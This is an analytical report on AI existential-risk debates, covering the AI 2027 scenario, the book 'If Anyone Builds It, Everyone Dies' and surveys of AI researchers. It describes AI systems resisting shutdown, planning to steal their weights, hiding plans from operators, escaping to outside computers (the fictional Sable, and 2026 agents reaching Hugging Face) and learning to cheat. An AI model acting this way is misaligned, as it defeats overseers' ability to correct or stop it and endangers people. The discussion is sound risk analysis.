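The best-known public discussions of AI 2027 don't focus only on the ending in which everyone dies. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His answer addressed the committee's dilemma but didn't favour either ending. In July 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released a popular video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, that presented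 both endings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, an article about Kokotajlo's later predicted dates, also mentioned the alternate ending.

MIRI's reviewer did give more weight to the fatal ending, but considered it the more realistic one, as the authors do. A handful of examples can't show which ending received more attention overall. That would require collecting the reviews, videos and speeches and measuring how much of their content covers each ending.

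Lifland recalls that the response was far larger than he had expected and that many readers focused on the year in the title. He was glad that people took the possibility of rapid progress more seriously, but some treated 2027 as a firm prediction or were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast. When the project published its newer model, journalists also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, although Lifland's name was on a label beside the graphs.

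### The dates and the arithmetic behind them

AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely single year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was 2028, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance of it happening by then. A median can be later than the most likely year if the forecaster also thinks the event could happen much later.

The forecast relied partly on measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI can complete. That length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. AI 2027 says the doublings might keep getting faster, and a small change in this assumption can shift the forecast date by years. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If each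 takes only 5% less time, they fit into 80 months. Such a curve therefore produces a date for unlimited ability whether or not real AI can keep following it.

Two critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, found problems in the timelines model. Lifland accepted some of their points and changed the model. An update in July 2025 made the median date for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later, and in December the authors corrected a wrongly drawn graph. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value.

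In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, about 49 months after publication instead of 32. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, with about a 20% chance still assigned to the end of 2027. His own median was 2035, or perhaps 2034, with superintelligence a year or two later. He gave these figures before the project's April 2026 update, and he already suspected that the dates were a little too late because of recent models and the growth in Anthropic's revenue.

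Whether a catastrophe can be prevented depends more on how fast the last stage goes than on the year it starts. In the story, superintelligence arrives only nine months after the superhuman programmer. Lifland's median for a similar interval is now two years, and he thinks it could take ten. With ten years, a committee could see the results of a mistaken decision and vote again.

Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubts that the last steps would be so quick. He told eWeek that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that developed over decades. In the story, officials waive the usual rules because they fear China. Officials could well do the same in a real arms race, but Castagna's objection points to a stage when people would have time to act, and AI 2027 gives them very little.

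### A forecast written as a story

A story writer has to choose one event where a forecaster would prefer to give a range. If a story contains 20 independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 12% (0.9²⁰). Some details in *AI 2027* are much less likely than 90%. Lifland remembers giving Agent-4's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, because nobody can predict an AI's goals exactly. Its authors never expected the whole story to come true, so a reader who takes all of it as a prediction misunderstands it.

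Always choosing the most likely event would cause a different error. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The most likely month is always an ordinary one, so a story written this way would contain no extraordinary events. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). AI 2027 includes some unlikely events for this reason, and Lifland thinks it should have included more, though he knew that each one would give critics something to attack.

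Readers can also mistake a forecast for what its authors want to happen. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a commenter defends the authors by citing a footnote in which they hope their scenario "does not come to pass", and Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety. The critic answers that someone can leave a company over safety and still share most of its assumptions. This is a fair reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

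A detailed story gives opponents specific claims to reject. Alexander hoped that people would say the scenario was totally wrong and write their own, and Lunt quoted him in *My AI Predictions for 2027* before doing so. The authors offered prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland was disappointed with most of the entries, but he still recommends that newcomers to the field pick one part of the scenario, explain why it is wrong and write what they think would happen instead.

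## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published on 16 September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, because afterwards they would lose to it. They think people shouldn't count on getting a vote like the one in *AI 2027*, where the committee votes on Agent-4 after the company has built it.

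Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2014 he was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment", and he spent the next decade working on the technical problem. *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the book as the point where he gave up on the technical approach.

Lawfare, a website about law and national security, quotes the book's main claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares sounds less certain in interviews. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that everyone dying was the most likely outcome. He asked Exame's readers to read the title as they would a warning that everyone on their bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might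 catch the bus, he said, but sensible people stop it before they argue about the exact odds.

### The argument in four steps

The argument starts from how engineers make modern AI. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that they grow it rather than craft it, a bit like an organism. To train a language model, they set up billions of numbers and have the model guess the next word of a text. A computer then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each number would have improved the guess, and adjusts them all. After enough repetitions the model writes well, but nobody chose the final numbers or knows what most of them do. A developer who finds that a model has a bad aim therefore can't fix it by rewriting a faulty line, as a programmer can with ordinary software.

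The second step in the argument is that an AI's aims will differ from ours. Training on hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals persistently, because they succeed more often. But training rewards a system's behaviour, whatever goal produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI could come to want something that went along with good behaviour in training, and nobody would notice the difference until the AI was powerful enough to get it another way.

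The third step in the argument is that a superintelligence with other aims would win, even if it didn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky, quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, said that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program stronger than any human, can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) therefore presents the loss of control as the one easy prediction about a future that is otherwise hard to predict.

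AI's lead over humans might also grow quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to the risk by MIRI staff that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, uses the board game Go as an example. Within a year, computers went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

Finally, the book argues that there is no second attempt. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with an AI that could succeed. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test repeatedly on the ground but cannot repair in space, so it has to work the first time.

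Someone can find every step likely and still not be nearly certain of the conclusion. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 66% (0.9⁴). To reach 99%, each step needs about 99.7%, which is a lot of confidence about a machine nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that living safely with a superintelligence also requires several things to go right. And the case for a halt doesn't depend on near-certainty, since a 66% chance that everyone dies would still be a strong reason to stop.

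### Why they expect the switch to fail

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons why an off switch would come too late. One is that the most powerful models run in corporate data centres, and their owners don't like to turn off a source of revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they kept the models online and dismissed each incident, saying that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count.

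The other reason is that a system smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, have moved to a hostile state's data centre, or have learned to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. Like Wiener's operator, they wouldn't know when to turn the machine off, in this case because it was deliberately keeping them from finding out.

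The incidents of 2026 support part of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an essay for the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares (writing as So8res) and Sabien (2026) write that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet, well before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The operators were slow, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. But people did find out, and the agents were far from superintelligent. The smaller copies on stolen computers remain speculation.

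### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The commenter Vaniver pointed out in an online discussion of the book that Sable goes rogue after its changes to itself make it too unlike the system its makers had trained. Sable copies itself to computers outside the company and hides. It still needs people to run the power stations and factories, so it doesn't kill them at once. Instead it engineers a disease that makes them depend on treatments designed by AI, and they hand over more and more computing power. Everyone dies once Sable no longer needs them.

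The story is a response to readers who accept that a machine could be clever but can't see how it would do anything in the physical world. Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it escapes, and at first it has no army of robots. It uses people's needs and institutions. The story also has no vote like the one *AI 2027* was built around, because nobody at Galvanic sees evidence against Sable in time to hold one.

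Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast, and like *AI 2027* it has too many details for all of them to come true. A reader's reaction to the disease, whether disbelief or fear, neither refutes nor supports the argument's four steps.

### The halt they ask for

Penguin, the publisher, says the book also explains "what it would take for humanity to survive". The book's *Resources for Chapter 13* answers that it would take a long global ban on advanced AI development. This is position 5, that only not building superintelligence can avert catastrophe.

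Soares explained to Exame how a ban could work. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so the United States and China could treat those chips like the material for nuclear bombs, track their location and let international inspectors monitor them. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from going ahead alone. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring, and it acknowledges that governments may have to destroy an unauthorised data centre by force.

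Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described a more preliminary goal to Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca). He wants countries to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict AI development if they decide to. This would let them pause development rather than stop a running system. He said the political will to use that ability doesn't exist yet.

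Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect inspections to last forever, and they hope to use the time to make people smart enough to solve alignment. The plan is strange by the standards of ordinary politics, but it assumes that alignment can be solved. On the book's website, the answer to "Is the situation hopeless?" is "No." In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Yudkowsky wished a happy "Coxon Day" to everyone who would one day celebrate it. A Los Angeles Times columnist took this to mean that it was not too late to change course (*Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026).

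### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had earlier sounded much closer to fatalism, in a post of 1 April 2022 in which MIRI announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. The date and title were jokes, but the pessimism was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from another writer, summarises the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. According to this summary, the post concludes that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, and that thinking of this as dying with dignity will help them do it.

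The log odds of a probability *p* are log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). On this scale, doubling the odds of survival always adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who counts bits therefore has as much reason as ever to keep working when survival is unlikely, whereas someone who counted percentage points might stop because the first improvement would seem to have almost no value.

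Even this post falls slightly short of fatalism, because Yudkowsky still thought that action could improve the chance of survival, though perhaps only from one tiny number to another. In practice, his view may be hard to distinguish from fatalism. The New York Times profile that Currier quotes on his blog begins with Yudkowsky telling the reporter there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Taken literally, that leaves a 0.5% chance for a successful halt and every other way he might survive. Yudkowsky has nevertheless spent years arguing for a halt, which fits the advice in his post.

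### What Yampolskiy thinks is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) of 99% is among the highest on record, makes the stronger claim that the control problem "is not solvable". In his view, the best people can hope for is a safer AI, which isn't good enough when a failure could end humanity. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, quotes a statement of this position in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*. It comes from the opening of an article by Berlinski, a journalist who has interviewed Yampolskiy.

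Full safety is a more reasonable standard for a superintelligence than for aircraft, because an airline can survive a crash and correct the fault. Suppose a superintelligence has a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills everyone. The chance of such a failure within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it keeps rising for as long as the machine runs. Safety engineers would have to keep lowering the yearly risk quickly to prevent the total risk from approaching 100%.

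Yudkowsky and Soares, like Yampolskiy, want a ban on superintelligence now, but for different reasons, which affect how long it must last. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is too hard for today's people and methods, so the ban can end when somebody solves it. Yampolskiy thinks no amount of research can make a superintelligence safe enough, so people can survive only by keeping the ban forever.

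### Looking for a fatalist

None of the best-known pessimists says that nothing can be done, though Shapira comes close. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026), a debate recorded in June 2026, he argued that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the result would be deadly even if they did. When an opponent suggested that warnings would make humanity act sanely, he replied that "humanity is generally insane". Yet his conversation with Berlinski and her readers includes a section on a pause button, advice on reaching elected representatives and a call to action.

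Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, may have come closest to the view that catastrophe is unavoidable. In a review of the book, he found its claims credible, hoped they were wrong and saw no way to avoid the outcome. This was his reaction as a reviewer, and he has not campaigned for that position. One reader argued in an online discussion that no treaty could do what the authors ask and that a more realistic book might have been called "Everyone's Going to Die", but he went on to consider other ideas.

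Critics and journalists mostly call Yudkowsky and Soares doomers or prophets of doom. Those labels describe how likely the two men think a catastrophe is, but readers can easily conclude that they have given up. Soares objected to that reading in Exame, pointing out that the first word of the book's title is "if".

Fatalism about whether superintelligence will be built is more common among people who are less afraid of AI. The reviewer in Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* thought that extinction was probably very unlikely, but also that "there may not really be a choice", because humanity has never stopped innovating even in the face of grave risks. Yudkowsky and Soares hold nearly the reverse view, that building superintelligence would almost inevitably lead to catastrophe but that nobody has to build it.

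### Objections and the authors' answers

The book divided reviewers. The Guardian recommended it, while a reviewer in the New Statesman called it "not a serious book". Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that its admirers include the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's conclusion is built into its definition of intelligence. The book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer events, and anything with unlimited ability to steer events will get what it wants by definition. Bensinger and colleagues in effect answer this by arguing separately that a superintelligence would have goals and that those goals would be wrong. The definition can't establish either point. It does make the third step, that the superintelligence would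 achieve its goals, look easier than it is, because being better than people at every mental task doesn't mean being able to overcome every physical obstacle.

Other critics say the book lacks evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has drawn accusations that it will destroy the world, wrote that the title would lead one to expect a book full of evidence. Adam Becker complained in The Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to make an evidence-based scientific case, and Semafor's reviewer found no way to disprove the case they make. Soares answers that the decisive evidence would be the disaster itself. He and Yudkowsky also treat escapes and hacks by today's AIs as signs of trouble. These incidents show that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but they show much less about what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a clever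 AI to behave well until it can win, which makes their theory hard to test with well-behaved AIs, a difficulty Anthropic acknowledged in 2023.

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised a more technical objection with Soares at a public event there. Language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI did. Soares told Exame that AIs learn tendencies rather than follow instructions. Developers now train them on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the AIs pick up whatever helps, including cheating and hoarding resources. Both could be right, since a model can understand human goals without sharing them. Experiments on present models can partly show how much of the human influence survives this further training, and that question deserves more attention than whether Sable is plausible.

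In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, an editor at Asterisk magazine, finds the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She says that they don't fully explain their premises, and her main complaint is that they persistently fail to change their minds. Neither author seems to have answered her directly. Vaniver defended them on one point, the value of research into a model's internal workings. The book calls the people who do this research heroes, but developers who can see that an AI has bad intentions may still not know how to make one without them. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, however, the researchers find the right training method because they can read what Safer-1 is thinking.

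The book's proposals met as much doubt as its warning. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that they seemed even less likely to him than software murdering everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country would have an incentive to rush ahead if it really understood the danger. They note that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies. But leaders accept that nuclear weapons kill because they have seen it happen. They have no such evidence for AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance" that it will end humanity. A government that believed him, or that thought the risk was a few per cent and the benefits very large, could refuse to sign a ban without being suicidal. Soares also argues, more persuasively, that countries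 often reach agreements quickly in a crisis, but this would help only if people survived the crisis.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The event on 11 March 2026 at which Kestin questioned Soares also provided some evidence of how the book's argument affects an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the people who came. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after the event.

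Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

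The largest changes came from the attendees who knew least about the subject. The table does not include one attendee who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

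Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts' fall occurred because they were better able to follow the counterarguments. But it could be chance, since only two of the ten experts changed, and if changes up and down were equally likely, both would go down one time in four. The pattern among the other groups is more reliable, although the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have realised how little they knew before, which would push those who changed most into the less familiar groups.

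The audience was also far from typical. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and a less interested audience might have reacted with indifference or irritation. Half of the attendees didn't complete both surveys.

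The study had no control group that heard a different talk or answered the questions twice without one. The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news probably didn't cause the change. But people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them, or because any hour spent thinking about AI would have had that effect. Anonymity reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat it. Nobody surveyed the attendees again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

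The answers to this question reveal little about whether people thought a catastrophe could be prevented, because they had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone could answer 70% and still think that a treaty would bring the risk close to zero. Soares wanted the audience to reach roughly that conclusion, and a second question about the risk under an enforced halt would have shown whether they did.

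### Does near-certain doom make people act?

No study seems to measure whether messages of near-certain doom from AI lead people to act or to give up. The Harvard survey comes closest. The share of respondents who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and the survey had no questions about whether respondents wrote to a politician, gave money or lost hope.

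The reactions to "Death with Dignity" are only anecdotes, and they conflict. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". Its alternative, playing to your outs, comes from card games, where a losing player assumes that the one card that could still win will turn up, and plays accordingly. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* presents the post as a way to keep people from giving up. It says that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, so Yudkowsky gave them a goal they could still make progress on. Another reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for help with mental health. The same message may well have opposite effects on different people. These readers were also mostly people who already cared a great deal about AI risk.

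Campaigners have been arguing without data about how strongly to warn the public about AI. Some prefer a moderate message that keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI believes that the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a clear warning. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book observed that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it makes better publicity. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people notice when campaigners talk about job losses while privately worrying about extinction. That is a good argument for honesty, but it doesn't show that a warning of extinction gets people to act.

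Research on health warnings suggests that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what they can do. If that holds for AI, the treaty in the last part of the book may affect readers as much as the frightening argument before it. People who see only the title or a figure like 99.5% get the frightening message without learning about the proposed remedy. MIRI could test some of this, because the last chapter sends readers to web pages about how to help. It could vary how hopeful those pages sound and count how many visitors contact a representative.

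## What surveys of AI experts found

Kestin and Soares asked the Harvard audience a slightly changed version of a question about extinction from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, far below the audience's 50.5% before the talk. The audience was unusually worried to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers are too calm. Researchers also disagree widely, and a few studies have tried to find out why.

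### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how worried they were and which ideas from AI safety research they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten responded. Most of those invited had published machine-learning papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were safety researchers.

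Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections that came up in earlier interviews with AI experts. The table shows the five most relevant here, with each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
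| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The opposing cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the last two statements. The clusters reflect correlations, so a given respondent may not fit neatly into either.

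Field came closest to asking about preventability with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which describes position 1 well. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement an average of 3.4, and those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.) Yudkowsky would have to disagree with "always just", but so would someone who thinks an off switch works only if engineers build it in beforehand. We therefore can't tell how many of those who didn't agree with the statement thought that people would lose control.

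The high agreement in the last row (78% in Field's abstract) is also hard to interpret, because Field didn't define "catastrophic". Since 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously.

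### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. Each would therefore have a reason to gain resources and stay on, even without an instinct for survival. If the hypothesis is right, a machine could resist being switched off without feeling pride or fear as HAL does.

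Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew less about such terms tended to be less concerned. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, may be partly to blame. One respondent said the top misconception was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

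Familiarity with AI safety concepts is only weakly linked to some opinions about risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23²). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who did not.

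Much of that difference may be due to the sample. The safety researchers' averages in the table are all exact sevenths (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, for example), so they probably come from only seven people. An average of 9 ÷ 7 is possible only if none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all 87 people who reached the last part of the survey rated the statement, about 20 of them knew scalable oversight, and three of those agreed. If the 20 included all seven safety researchers, three of the other 13 (23%) agreed. That is still below 41%, but with so few people the gap could easily be chance.

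Safety researchers know these terms because of their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were already worried, so concern can lead to familiarity as well as result from it. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is a large part of the concept.

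Field tested whether reading about the danger raises concern. Each respondent read one of four short, randomly assigned passages: an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they lack information. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and an average of fewer than 25 people read each one, so Field could have missed a moderate effect.

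AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed much larger samples and asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who had thought about it a little or very little gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the gap between these groups should have been larger, though thinking about a subject is different from knowing its literature.

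### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

A better test would give sceptics weeks to study the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The eleven participants who were concerned about AI risk were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might matter so much this century. Members of the two groups also argued online and in regular video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

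The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or with a tiny economy, for at least a million years. That definition is narrower than this report's definition of an AI catastrophe. It excludes the ending of *Colossus*, where billions live on under a computer's rule.

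| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI becomes the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
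| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Two months of argument hardly changed the sceptics' views. The concerned group's views changed more, but mostly because GPT-4 had just come out and politicians and the public were paying attention. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited the policy response. The sceptics could summarise the opposing arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they remained unconvinced. There were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't say how common such sceptics are among AI researchers.

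Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of how humans had driven many large mammals to extinction on most continents.

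The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. Cruxes are hard to find because a forecast already includes what the forecaster expects to learn, so only an event the forecaster thinks unlikely can change it dramatically. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happened, that person's estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, it would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

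One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which measures AI's abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory, and a positive finding would have worried them. Years without one would have reassured the concerned group. Even so, the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, roughly 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Economic effects and progress on most AI abilities were weak cruxes, though people argue about them far more often.

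Each group found it highly informative whether its own peers changed their minds. That could be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely assume that their peers had learned something. The sceptics had said they would respond to real events, so it would be worth asking them again now that AI agents have broken out of a test and into Hugging Face.

Many sceptics still thought the problem deserved attention. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

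### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers about the future of AI four times since 2016. Respondents answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year with a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task |
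|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 question was about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found the same 5% for that question.

The median answer to the general question, about AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so when about half of them answer 10% or more, a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that when the answers to three versions of the question are combined,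 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The organisers sent 19,874 invitations to authors from six leading venues and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, before excluding people invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The responses predate every incident of 2026.

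Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many of its questions took the doomers' point of view, and that some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at everything. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related criticism that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea of a threat, and that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

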